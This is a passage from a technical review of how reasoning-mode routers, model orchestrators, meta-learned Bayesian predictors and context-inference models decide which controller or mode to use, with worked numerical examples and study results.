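Easy questions also count for more, because they need fewer tokens in either mode. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Fang and colleagues report average lengths of 1,919 tokens for the original reasoning model and 447 for a short-answer model. On the AIME competition problems, the averages are 18,063 and 1,128. At p = 0.5, the same difference in reward has about three times as much effect for a typical GSM8K problem, where short answers do well, as for an AIME problem, where long reasoning does much better.

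Both distortions favour short answers, and the model collapsed. Within 120 training steps, the number of long answers fell below 10 of the 1,024 sampled at each step. The model then gave short answers to easy and hard questions alike.

Fang and colleagues corrected this by separating the control token from the rest of the answer. They gave the token a fixed coefficient α of 1/1,000, whatever the answer's length, and averaged the signal over the remaining tokens separately. The bracket becomes α(1 − p) + αp, which equals α, so both distortions disappear.

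The value of α still matters. With α = 0.5, the model learned faster which mode to choose, but Fang and colleagues warn that the model may give up on short answers too early. The short mode may learn to answer questions that it fails at first, just as the delivery robot's planner needed 100 deliveries to become useful. With α = 1/1,000, the model initially used more long reasoning, but the short mode then improved and took over the easier questions.

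| Test | Accuracy, original reasoning model | Accuracy, Thinkless | Average tokens, original | Average tokens, Thinkless | Share of long answers, Thinkless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |

Thinkless clearly learned to reason more on harder tests. When a separate language model judged difficulty instead, it sent only 47% of the AIME problems to long reasoning, and that combination solved 17% of them. But training also shortened Thinkless's long answers, so not all the savings come from choosing well. On AIME, it used long reasoning every time and still needed 61% fewer tokens. The loss of more than four points on MATH-500 is also large enough to matter.

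### Two later repairs

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, encountered the same collapse in August 2026 with models that answer questions about documents and charts. Under ordinary GRPO, the model soon stopped reasoning altogether. Their solution gives the control token its own reward, based on the entropy H of the choice. H is 1 when both modes are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain. Leaving out a term that keeps the model from starting with some other token, the reward is

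w × [(1 − a)H + a(1 − H)]

In the version with the best overall balance, a starts training at about 0.02, reaches 0.5 after 40% of the steps and ends near 1. The model is therefore rewarded more for staying undecided early on, which keeps both modes in use, and more for committing to one mode later.

The factor w favours the mode that answers correctly more often, but it can be unreliable when samples are small. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, long reasoning gets 13 of 15 answers right and the direct mode gets 1 of 1, so a plain comparison would favour the direct mode on the basis of a single answer. They therefore add a term that supports the model's existing preference when the sample is this lopsided and both modes do well. Another term favours reasoning when both modes do badly and direct answers when both do moderately or very well. These rules and their thresholds are human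 judgements about when to reason, although Wang and colleagues present the method as free of such judgements.

The trained model reasoned on 24% of questions in ChartQA, a fairly easy test about charts, and on 62% in the harder OCR-Reasoning. Its accuracy was 89.1% on ChartQA and 26.5% on OCR-Reasoning. When the researchers forced it to reason every time, it scored 88.5% and 26.1%, so the main benefit of choosing when to reason was less computing. When trained without the early reward for staying undecided, the model never reasoned, and its accuracy on OCR-Reasoning fell to 18.7%.

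In October 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*) simplified the training further with a method called RPO. After a supervised stage that teaches both modes, RPO trains only the token that selects between them. For every question, the model must produce eight short and eight long answers, so neither mode can disappear from the training data.

RPO compares each mode's number of correct answers on a question with that mode's average on other questions, rather than comparing the two modes directly. Suppose the averages are 4 of 8 for short answers and 6 of 8 for long ones, with the same spread. On a question where short answers succeed 6 times and long ones 7, the short mode is 2 above its average and the long mode only 1. If both modes are equally likely, the update moves toward short answers, although long ones were correct more often. RPO also adds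 a small bonus for short answers, but this bonus cancels when the method standardises the rewards within each mode.

The researchers estimate that, for a model with 8 billion parameters, RPO needs about 2% of the training computation of AdaptThink, another method from 2025. But it is less accurate than Thinkless on the same small model, averaging 51.3% on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 against 54.6%. The loss was larger on Qwen3-8B, which scored 78.6% across three mathematics tests when it always reasoned, 63.8% after the supervised stage and 62.0% after RPO. The trained model still gave short answers to 44% of the AIME 2024 problems, although the original model had solved only a quarter of the test's problems in that mode. Training one token can prevent collapse, but it doesn't ensure that the model reasons on the questions that need it.

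### The GPT-5 router

The best-known router of this kind chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model in GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and whether the user explicitly asked for hard thinking. OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

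The router failed for part of GPT-5's first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He promised to change how the router chose and to make it clearer which model was answering. Within a week, users on paid plans could choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes themselves.

Altman also reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. But in December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the router for users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, who now got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves. A person familiar with the matter told *Wired* that the router had reduced the number of daily users.

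Subscribers on the more expensive plans kept automatic switching at that point. The router's current status is less clear. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues still described GPT-5 as relying on undisclosed routing, but they cite OpenAI's 2025 system card, which can't show how the service works now.

The three training signals can conflict. Suppose that on 1,000 queries the fast model gives 800 correct answers and 50 users switch away from it, while the reasoning model gives 900 correct answers but 200 users switch because they don't want to wait. If a correct answer counts as +1 and a switch as −1, the fast model scores 750 and the reasoning model 700. A router trained to maximize this reward would therefore learn to choose the less accurate model.

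OpenAI's announcement didn't give the weights of the signals, so we can't tell how much the router was rewarded for accuracy and how much for satisfaction. The router may have sent difficult questions to the right model even though it was withdrawn and, if *Wired*'s source is right, lost users. Academic benchmarks score routers on correctness, sometimes combined with cost, so a router could do well on them and still fail as a product.

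### Orchestrators that learn to delegate

A router picks one model to answer, while an orchestrator can combine several. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained to coordinate seven worker models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The workers are frozen, meaning their parameters don't change.

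For each problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a worker, an instruction in ordinary language and the earlier answers that the worker receives. The output of the last step is the final answer. On one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one worker to devise an algorithm and another to implement it using the first worker's answer.

The training used GRPO on only 960 problems. A plan earned 0 if software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was correct. GRPO then scored each plan by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of all the plans for the same problem, and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, if four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their scores are about +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5, so the two successful plans become more likely.

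Across seven tests, the Conductor averaged 77.27%, compared with 74.78% for its best worker, GPT-5. Picking the best worker for each test would give 75.8%, so ordinary routing could account for about 1 point of the 2.5-point gain. The rest must come from choosing workers well within a test, giving better instructions or combining answers.

A second comparison ran the workers under the same, more restricted settings on three tests that the Conductor hadn't trained on. The Conductor averaged 61.93%, against 52.34% for the best worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Picking the best worker for each test would give only 52.6%, so simple routing explains almost none of this larger gain. The Conductor had the advantage of calling about three workers per problem. But on four other tests it also beat workers that could revise their own answers up to five times, so the extra calls don't fully explain the gain.

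The instructions also seem to matter. A smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one but scored lower on a programming test. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions. The arbiters in earlier sections lacked this form of influence, since a gate can choose an expert but can't give it instructions on how to approach the problem.

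The Conductor's reward applies to the whole plan, so a good first step gets a low score if a later step fails. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual decisions. Its orchestrator sets one intermediate goal at a time and plans how to reach it. During training, the system returns to an earlier point, tries a different goal or plan from there, and compares the outcomes. This separates the effect of a decision from the effects of what came before it.

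The score for each decision also depends on how much evidence there is. If k of the n attempts that follow a decision succeed, the score is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n attempts. One success in one attempt scores 0.83, while two in four scores 0.92, because the larger sample is stronger evidence that the decision can work. Good and excellent decisions are hard to tell apart, since four successes in four attempts score 0.996, only slightly more than two in four. On seven benchmarks, Liu and colleagues report gains of 0.7 to 3.8 points over the strongest rival methods.

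The largest publicly described system of this kind is probably Kimi's Agent Swarm. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Its developer, Moonshot, reported that one version could coordinate up to 100 sub-agents and a later one up to 300. Zhang surveyed 84 works and found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. In E³-ORCH, too, training directly rewards goals and plans, and the orchestrator learns when to stop only indirectly.

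### Does being chosen often mean being important?

*Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (Ghosh, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers can treat the experts an orchestrator chooses most often as the essential ones and remove the rest. The orchestrator arranged ten experts in sequence after reading the first 30 tokens of each one's output. For each expert, the study measured how strongly the others tended to pass work to it. It also measured the expert's "intrinsic importance", which is how much a small change in the representation of its output would change the probability of choosing it.

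The two measures agreed on GSM8K, partly on a programming test and least on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some experts received a lot of work but what they wrote hardly affected the orchestrator's choice, while others received little work but influenced the choice strongly.

This shows that frequent selection can reflect a fixed preference more than a response to the expert's work. The frequently chosen experts may still have contributed a lot to the answers, because the second measure concerns the orchestrator's choice, not the accuracy lost without the expert. The formula can even give an expert a low score because the orchestrator is confident in it. With a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability contains the factor 1 − P, where P is the probability of choosing the expert, and this factor falls from 0.5 at P = 0.5 to 0.01 at P = 0.99.

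Ghosh and colleagues also removed the expert with the highest intrinsic importance. On MMLU, this changed how the orchestrator passed work between experts 5.5 times as much as it changed the choice of first expert. On the programming test, the choice of first expert changed more than the handoffs did. Both results again describe the orchestrator's behaviour. The ten experts were variants of only three models, differing in the randomness of their word choice, so a near-copy might have replaced a removed expert with little loss.

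A more direct test would be to remove each expert in turn, let the orchestrator choose again among the others, and count how many correct answers are lost. The experiments on Qwen3 in the previous section came closer to this because they measured how removing an expert changed the model's predictions.

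## Arbiters that learn how to update their own weights

Once trained, a gate or router stops learning from its results. Hand-written rules such as Hedge keep learning, but a designer has to decide how strongly they respond to each result. An arbiter can instead learn how strongly to respond from experience with many tasks, which is meta-learning in the strict sense.

In *memory-based meta-learning*, the arbiter is a network that keeps some trace of what it has seen. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) updates a fixed set of numbers after every input. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at the earlier inputs themselves. Training repeats four steps:

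1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Draw a new task at random.
3. Let the network predict or act in that task, one step at a time.
4. Adjust its parameters to reduce its errors or increase its reward.

After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the network can still adapt to a new task through its *activations*, the temporary values it computes from the current input and its memory.

Such a network doesn't need to contain separate controllers. In the simplest experiments, each "controller" is a hypothesis about the data, such as that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The network outputs only one prediction, and researchers infer from it how much weight it gives each hypothesis.

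### Why training leads to Bayesian averaging

Suppose each training task is a series of tosses of one coin. Half the coins land heads 70% of the time and half 30%, and the network is not told which kind it has. Out of 1,000 series from each kind, about 343 from the 70% coins and 27 from the 30% coins begin with three heads. So after three heads, the coin is the 70% kind in 343 of 370 cases, or 93%. The fourth toss is heads in about 248 of those 370 cases, or 67%.

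The usual training error is *log loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to what happened. If heads follows in a share f of cases and the network predicts q, its average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

f ln(f/q) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q))

The extra loss is zero when the prediction q equals f and positive otherwise. With f = 0.67, a prediction of 50% adds 0.06 to the loss per toss, and a prediction of 70% adds 0.002. Training therefore pushes the network toward 67%, the average of the two coins' predictions weighted 93% and 7%.

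In general, the best predictor gives controller i the weight

wᵢ = πᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ πⱼPⱼ

where πᵢ is its *prior*, the share of training tasks in which it is the right one, and Pᵢ is the probability that it gave to everything seen so far. For the 70% coin, this is 0.5 × 0.343 / (0.5 × 0.343 + 0.5 × 0.027), or 93% again. The formula is Bayes' rule. It is also Hedge with η = 1, log loss and starting weights equal to the priors.

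The network learns the priors from its training tasks. If only 10% of the training coins had been the 70% kind, the weight after three heads would be 59%. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how much a learned prior improves prediction. They trained one transformer on coins with a 20% or 80% chance of heads and another on coins with every possible bias, then tested both transformers on coins of the first type. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower. For exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

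In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed the Bayesian account of this kind of training. The memory only has to hold *sufficient statistics*, a summary of everything in the past that is relevant to the next prediction. With the two coins, the number of heads minus the number of tails is enough, because each head multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3. A network with no memory would make the same prediction after three heads as after three tails. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal (2025) found that small transformers matched exact Bayesian answers to within about a thousandth of a bit, while memoryless networks of similar capacity had errors many times larger.

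The argument describes the best possible predictor. A real network approaches that predictor only if some setting of its parameters can represent it and training finds that setting.

### Comparing the computations

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested LSTM networks on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the best strategy. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of an unknown coin. The other four were two-option bandit tasks, where the agent also had to decide how long to keep exploring. Each episode had 20 steps and a new setting, such as a new coin bias. The trained networks made almost the same predictions as the Bayes-optimal agents and earned almost the same reward in the bandit tasks.

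Two agents can produce the same outputs by different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. Agent A *simulates* agent B if a fixed translation turns each of B's states into one of A's, and the translated states still match A's after every input and give the same outputs. For coin tosses, the Bayesian agent's state is a count of heads and tails, so it simulates the network if a fixed translation recovers the correct counts from the network's state after every toss.

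The Bayesian agents simulated the networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayesian agents accurately, probably because the networks stored unnecessary detail. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may store them as two states. A translation can map both states to "two heads, one tail", but it can't tell from that count which state the network was in.

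These results show that the trained networks act on the right information, but leave open whether they calculate anything like Bayes' rule. The translation was itself a small neural network, and in many tasks it could also match the states of *untrained* LSTMs to those of the Bayesian agent. An untrained network's state tends to be different after each history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from it. The trained networks differ in that their outputs also fit the translated states.

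### Sources that switch without warning

In those tasks, nothing changed within an episode. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) used sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumped at unannounced moments. An ideal predictor has to weigh hypotheses about when the jumps happened as well as about the current probability. There are 2²⁵⁵ ways to divide such a sequence into segments, but for some patterns of switching, known algorithms efficiently compute the exact average over all of them.

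One of these algorithms, PTW (partition tree weighting), assumes a 50% chance of a switch at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another, LIN, considers every possible division but makes different assumptions about how likely each is. The researchers trained five types of network on sequences from each pattern: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, versions of both with an extra memory called a stack, and a transformer.

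On LIN's pattern, every network in all ten training runs matched the algorithm almost exactly. On PTW's pattern, the best run of each type came close to the optimum, though the simple recurrent network had a slightly larger error. Some types also trained less reliably than others. When switches came at fixed intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as an algorithm that is told when each switch happens.

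The researchers then tested the networks on segments of random length. Those trained on LIN's pattern performed about as well as LIN, which is no longer optimal for such segments. Those trained on PTW's pattern did slightly better than PTW, but the more closely a network had matched PTW in training, the worse it did on the new pattern. On sequences up to 16 times longer than in training, all the networks got worse without failing completely, and the two LSTM types declined least. Some of that decline comes from the data, because the positions of the switches in PTW's pattern depend on the length of the sequence.

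*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended this to numerical prediction. Its transformers received 30 examples of a linear rule that changed once, between the 10th and 20th example. A transformer given only this range as a hint closely tracked the Bayesian average over all possible change times. One without the hint could learn the range from its training sequences. Transformers that weren't given the exact time also predicted less accurately before the change than one that was, because they had to allow for a change that might already have happened.

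### Weighing whole classes of rule

An arbiter may also have to choose between kinds of explanation. In an example from *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a hidden rule pairs each of 16 symbols with another. The rule may shift every symbol by the same number of places, or it may be any one-to-one pairing. The first pair fits both explanations equally well. If the rule is a shift, that pair determines all the others, whereas an arbitrary pairing would match the shift on the second pair only one time in 15, and then on the third one time in 14. If both explanations start out equally likely, the shift has 94% of the weight after two matching pairs and 99.5% after three.

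A small transformer learned to weigh these two explanations fairly accurately when the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15. It failed completely when the researchers gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence, even though a header listed their order. In related tests that needed arithmetic, a network 112 times larger failed in the same way. Arbitrary symbols worked if their meanings stayed fixed throughout training. Symbols with changing meanings also worked when the rule needed no arithmetic, such as "applying the rule twice returns the original symbol". A network can therefore weigh two hypotheses only if it can tell which one the evidence fits.

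Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on a mixture of three families of sequences without revealing which family each sequence came from. After only four symbols, the larger models' losses were within about 0.005 bits of the loss of a predictor that weights the three families by Bayes' rule. But Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that a matching loss doesn't show that the network computes those weights.

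### Navigation in people and trained agents

Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, studied how people and networks choose between two strategies. Across three experiments, 401 people navigated an 8-by-8 grid of squares, each containing a picture of a different object or an obstacle. They first saw the grid from above with its objects hidden, and clicked on highlighted squares to reveal between 2 and 16 landmarks and then the goal. They then started four steps from the goal and could see only the goal object, the object on their own square and those on the four neighbouring squares.

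At each step, they could click on an arrow or on the picture of a neighbouring object. Both led to the same squares, but an arrow is useful to someone who has a sense of the goal's direction, and a picture to someone who recognises a neighbour. The pictures appeared in random order, so their positions gave no clue to direction. Every trial had a new layout and new objects, so nobody could learn a route.

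In the first experiment, 200 people took the fewest steps when they could choose freely between arrows and pictures. They took slightly more with arrows alone, more again when the computer chose the method at random, and the most with pictures alone. When free to choose, they used arrows on 73.8% of steps in open grids and 63.6% in grids with obstacles. They tended to switch to pictures next to the goal, a landmark or an object they had already passed. People who relied almost entirely on one method took more steps than those who mixed them. The two later experiments replicated these patterns.

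To test whether people click on familiar pictures because it helps or simply because they like to, Lan and colleagues trained 20 LSTM agents on the same task, with a reward for reaching the goal quickly and a new map on every trial. They then froze the agents' parameters and tested them on further maps. The agents used directions on 73.2% of steps and switched to neighbouring objects in the same places as people did, which suggests that the switches are useful. But obstacles slowed the agents in general, whereas they hurt people mainly when only arrows were available.

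Each agent had 100 memory units. The researchers identified the 10 whose activity best predicted the agent's preferences among directions ("vector" units), the 10 that best predicted its preferences among objects ("transition" units), and 10 that predicted neither well. They then switched off each group in turn:

| Units switched off | Most harmful when the agent could use | Effect when it could choose freely |
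|---|---|---|
| Vector | Directions only | More steps, and less use of directions |
| Transition | Objects only | More steps, and less use of objects |

The vector units and the transition units both mattered more than the 10 control units. The positions of the agent and the goal were easiest to read from the vector units, while the transition units gave the clearest signal of whether a landmark or the goal was next to the agent.

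This is good evidence that the agents developed partly separate machinery for the two strategies, but it is less clear that they developed an arbiter. The researchers had built the two types of action into the task and picked units that predicted one type or the other, so some loss of that type was to be expected. They didn't identify any units that weigh the strategies against each other. The agents also received a number for how unreliable each remembered location was, so they had to learn how to use a measure of reliability, but not how to build one from a track record.

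### The range of tasks built into the rule

A learned updating rule suits the tasks it was trained on, including how often they change. Suppose one network has trained on the two coins from earlier, and another on tosses where the 70% and 30% coins have a 10% chance of swapping before each toss. Both are then given 14 heads in 20 tosses, followed by three tails in a row. If each network updates ideally for the tosses it trained on, the first network's weight for the 70% coin falls only from 99.9% to 98.6%. The second network's weight cannot exceed 90% before any toss, and after the three tails it is at most 33%.

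The second network recovers much faster from a real change, but it is less accurate when nothing changes. Its predicted probability of heads never exceeds 66%, however long the 70% coin stays in use. Neither network can detect that its assumed rate of change is wrong unless that rate also varied during training.

Feder and Urbanke observed the first network's problem in transformers trained only on sources that never change. After 256 symbols, they replaced the two hidden rules that generated the sequence. The transformer's errors closely followed those of a Bayesian predictor that assumes all the data came from one unchanged source. At symbol 1,024, its loss was still 0.35 bits per symbol higher than it would have been without the change.

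Transformers can implement faster forgetting. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with suitable parameters, they can discard old data and restart well enough that their regret grows at the lowest possible rate in changing bandit tasks. Whether they learn to do this depends on training, and nothing in the training of the transformers in Feder and Urbanke's test encouraged it.

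More data doesn't help if the right hypothesis is missing. In another test, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the labels of the symbols so that the sequences no longer fitted any source in the training range. In theory, the transformer's loss should stay 2.24 bits per symbol above that of a predictor that knows the source. After 1,024 symbols, it was 2.31 bits above.

A user also can't always correct the prior by first showing the network well-chosen examples. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained networks on coins with every possible bias and then tried to adapt them to a mixture of coins with biases of 20% and 80%. Examples can concentrate the probability such a network assigns around one bias, but they can't split it between two distant ones. Even with artificial inputs optimised for the purpose, the network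 didn't reach the best possible performance, though it did after further training of all its parameters.

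## What goes wrong when the context changes

Every arbiter described so far relies on the past, whether it stores results in running averages, in a gate's connections or in a prior learned from many tasks. A *context shift* is a change after which the old link between context and best controller no longer holds. For the delivery robot, such a change can cause four different failures:

- The record is stale. Builders put up a wall in the old building and the habit starts to fail, but the arbiter keeps choosing it because of a year of good results.
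- A new situation looks like an old one. The robot starts work in a building with the same carpets and doors as the old one, so the arbiter classifies it as "familiar building" and chooses the habit, which has never been there.
- No controller is competent. A flood closes most of the corridors, and neither the habit nor the planner can find a dry route. The weights still add up to 1, so one of them still drives.
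- The controllers themselves have changed. A software update makes the planner faster but less accurate, and its record now describes a program that no longer exists.

Deliveries may be late each time, but the remedies differ. Discarding old results helps with the wall but not with the flood.

### How long a stale record lasts

Suppose controller A has a loss of 0.1 per trial and controller B has 0.5, so the arbiter uses A. Then A's loss jumps to 1.0 while B's stays at 0.5. If the arbiter keeps running averages with a forgetting factor γ, A's average after n more trials is

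1 − 0.9γⁿ

and the arbiter switches to B once this passes 0.5. An arbiter that adds up all losses takes much longer. After 1,000 earlier trials, the totals are 100 for A and 500 for B, and each new trial closes the gap by only 0.5.

| Record | Trials until the switch | Extra loss by then | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average, γ = 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 23% |
| Running average, γ = 0.99 | 59 | 30 | 7% |
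| Plain sum over 1,000 earlier trials | 800 | 400 | 3% |

Forgetting quickly makes the average noisier, as the last column shows. The column gives the standard deviation of the average as a percentage of the standard deviation of a single trial. For a running average of independent trials, this ratio is √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)). Suppose A fails on 40% of trips and B on 50%, and nothing changes. With γ = 0.9, B looks better roughly a quarter of the time by chance. With γ = 0.99, this falls to about 2%. Fast forgetting therefore suits controllers that differ a lot and change often, but it does harm when the differences are small.

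### The fixed-share rule

Hedge has the same problem as the plain sum, because its weights depend on total losses. With η = 1, B's weight after the first 1,000 trials is about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, and it too needs 800 trials to recover. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this with a small change called *fixed share*. After each Hedge update, every controller gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the arbiter redistributes what it has collected. In the simplest version, all N controllers get equal parts:

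wᵢ = (1 − α)vᵢ + α/N

Here vᵢ is the weight right after the Hedge update. With two controllers and α = 0.01, no weight can fall below 0.5%. In the example, B's weight settles at about 1.5% while A is better, which adds about 0.006 to the loss per trial. B's weight passes 50% eight trials after the change. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out that the rule becomes an ordinary Bayesian mixture at α = 0 and a mixture with fixed weights at α = 1.

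The guarantee uses a harder benchmark than the best single controller. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes it in three steps: split the data into segments, select an expert for each segment, and add up their losses. The arbiter knows neither where the segments begin nor which expert is best in each. Herbster and Warmuth proved that its extra loss over the best such division is still only of order

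k log N + k log(T/k)

for k changes in T trials. This holds for log loss and some similar measures. For log loss, the original version of the rule, which never returns any of a controller's share to that controller, has a more exact limit. In the analysis in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), it comes to

ln N + k ln(N − 1) − k ln α − (T − 1 − k) ln(1 − α)

With 10 controllers, 1,000 trials and three changes, the best α is 0.003, and the extra loss is at most 29. Setting α about thirty times too high, at 0.1, raises this limit to 121, while setting it thirty times too low raises it only to 37, so when changes are rare, it is safer to underestimate their frequency. Another algorithm, built from the specialists described earlier, does almost as well without knowing the number of changes.

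The limit is weaker when losses are only known to lie between 0 and 1, growing roughly as √(ST log(NT/S)) for N controllers, T trials and S segments. A version of fixed share in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) also limits the regret in every stretch of up to τ trials, as well as over the whole run. For 10 controllers and τ = 1,000, that limit is about 270, which still allows one very bad stretch and doesn't include any loss from switching controllers.

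A more basic weakness of fixed share is that it keeps no record of which controller did best in each context. If the robot alternates weekly between two buildings, the rule has to find the right controller again after every move.

### Inferring a hidden context

Keeping a record for each context helps only if the arbiter can tell which context it is in. According to *Structuring the World*, a review of statistical learning, people rarely have reliable information about whether the context has changed, or whether a changed context is new or familiar, so they have to infer both. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* gives the example of lifting an object of unknown weight, where its size and texture suggest whether to treat it as heavy or light. These cues can mislead, as when an empty box looks full.

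Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, built a model of how people learn and choose movements when contexts change. Each context has its own memory, which acts as a controller. Before a movement, the model uses recent experience and any visible cue to calculate the probability of each known context and of a new one. It then blends the memories according to these probabilities. After the movement, it revises the probabilities based on the result and updates each memory in proportion to the probability of its context. If a new context has become likely enough, the model creates a memory for it.

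Results can quickly correct a misleading cue. Suppose a building's appearance gives a 90% probability that it is the old building, 8% that it is a second one the robot knows, and 2% that it is somewhere new. The first trip takes 30 seconds longer than forecast. If a delay of that size has a 1% chance in the old building, 20% in the second and 10% somewhere new, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to 33%, 59% and 7%. After another delay of the same size, they are 3%, 92% and 6%. The arbiter has stopped applying its records for the old building, but it hasn't changed them.

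Heald and colleagues call this change in how strongly memories are expressed *apparent learning*, as opposed to *proper learning*, which changes the memories themselves. To separate the two, they asked people to reach for a target while holding a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways. Eight participants practised against this force for 125 trials and then had 15 trials with the opposite force, which removed most of what they had learned. Next, the handle held the hand on a straight path, so participants made no errors to learn from. They still began to push as if the first force had returned.

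Another eight people had two trials with the original force early in this last phase. The old adaptation came back strongly and lasted to the end of the experiment. In a standard model with one fast and one slow learning process, it should have faded quickly. The context model fitted better for six of the eight people in each group.

These groups are small, and other explanations remain possible. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* presents a rival model that also updates several processes in parallel, including some that don't immediately affect behaviour, but it doesn't use the same probabilistic inference about contexts. A further experiment by Heald and colleagues supports graded inference. They tested 24 people on trials in which the visual cue and the force could conflict. After training, a single trial changed a memory most when both cue and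 force matched that memory's context, least when neither did, and by an intermediate amount when only one did.

This kind of inference can miss gradual change. The model creates a new memory only when its existing ones cannot explain what happens, so when a force grows slowly, the model updates an old memory instead. Heald and colleagues use this to explain why people take longer to unlearn a force that was introduced gradually. If a building changed by one corridor a month, a robot with the same mechanism would overwrite its record of the old layout.

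### Why a gate can be confident and wrong

A trained gate usually has no output for unfamiliar situations, so its softmax divides all the weight among its experts. If the gate is linear, an unfamiliar input can even shift more of the weight to one expert. Suppose the scores are 4 and 0, which give weights of 98% and 2%. Doubling the strength of every input feature doubles the scores to 8 and 0, and the weights become 99.97% and 0.03%, even if the gate never received an input that strong in training.

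A weight of 99.97% also scores an expert only relative to the others, so the expert may still perform badly. The gate's routing may have settled early in training, as it does in many language models, but this problem would remain if it had settled late.

### When no strategy fits

*Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity* (Collins and Koechlin, 2012) proposed the PROBE model, in which a controller has to be good enough, not just better than its rivals. Each controller is a strategy that links stimuli to responses and predicts the outcome of each response. Its *absolute reliability* is the probability that it matches the current situation, allowing for the possibility that no known strategy does.

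The system also has to predict outcomes in case the situation is unknown, which is difficult because an unknown situation could be like anything. In *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making*, Koechlin (2014) explains that this estimate treats all outcomes as equally probable. If feedback is either positive or negative, each has a probability of one half.

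A strategy takes control if its reliability is above one half. Reliabilities are probabilities that add up to 1, so at most one strategy can qualify. Suppose the current strategy has a reliability of 90%, an alternative has 8%, and the remaining 2% goes to "none". The current strategy predicts a 90% chance of success for its chosen response, while the alternative predicts 10% for the same response. The table shows what happens after two failures in a row, leaving out the model's allowance for further changes.

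| Failures | Current strategy | Alternative | None fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 82% | 6% |

The alternative takes over. But if two alternatives had started with 4% each and made the same prediction, each would have 41% after two failures, and no strategy would qualify.

In that case PROBE creates a new strategy by mixing old ones from long-term memory, weighted by how well they suit the visible cues, and adding some randomness. The new strategy starts with a reliability of at most one third, so it controls behavior only provisionally while it learns from the results. If its reliability passes one half before that of any older strategy, the model keeps it. If an older strategy passes one half first, the model discards the new one and returns to the older one. The model monitors a limited number of strategies at once. When it reaches the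 limit, it stops monitoring the least recently used one but keeps it in long-term memory.

Collins and Koechlin tested this on 22 people, who saw one of three digits on each trial and pressed one of four buttons. The correct button brought positive feedback 90% of the time and the others 10%. After every 36 to 54 trials, the correct button for every digit changed without warning. In one session the new combination of digits and buttons was always unfamiliar, while in the other the same three combinations kept returning.

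After a change, people's accuracy rose from about 2% to 90% in roughly 30 trials, and it rose faster when earlier combinations returned. One correct answer also made people more likely to answer correctly when the next digit was different, which suggests that they retrieved a whole combination rather than each pairing separately. PROBE reproduced both results, but a model with a fixed set of strategies did not, nor did a model that created new strategies without a probation period.

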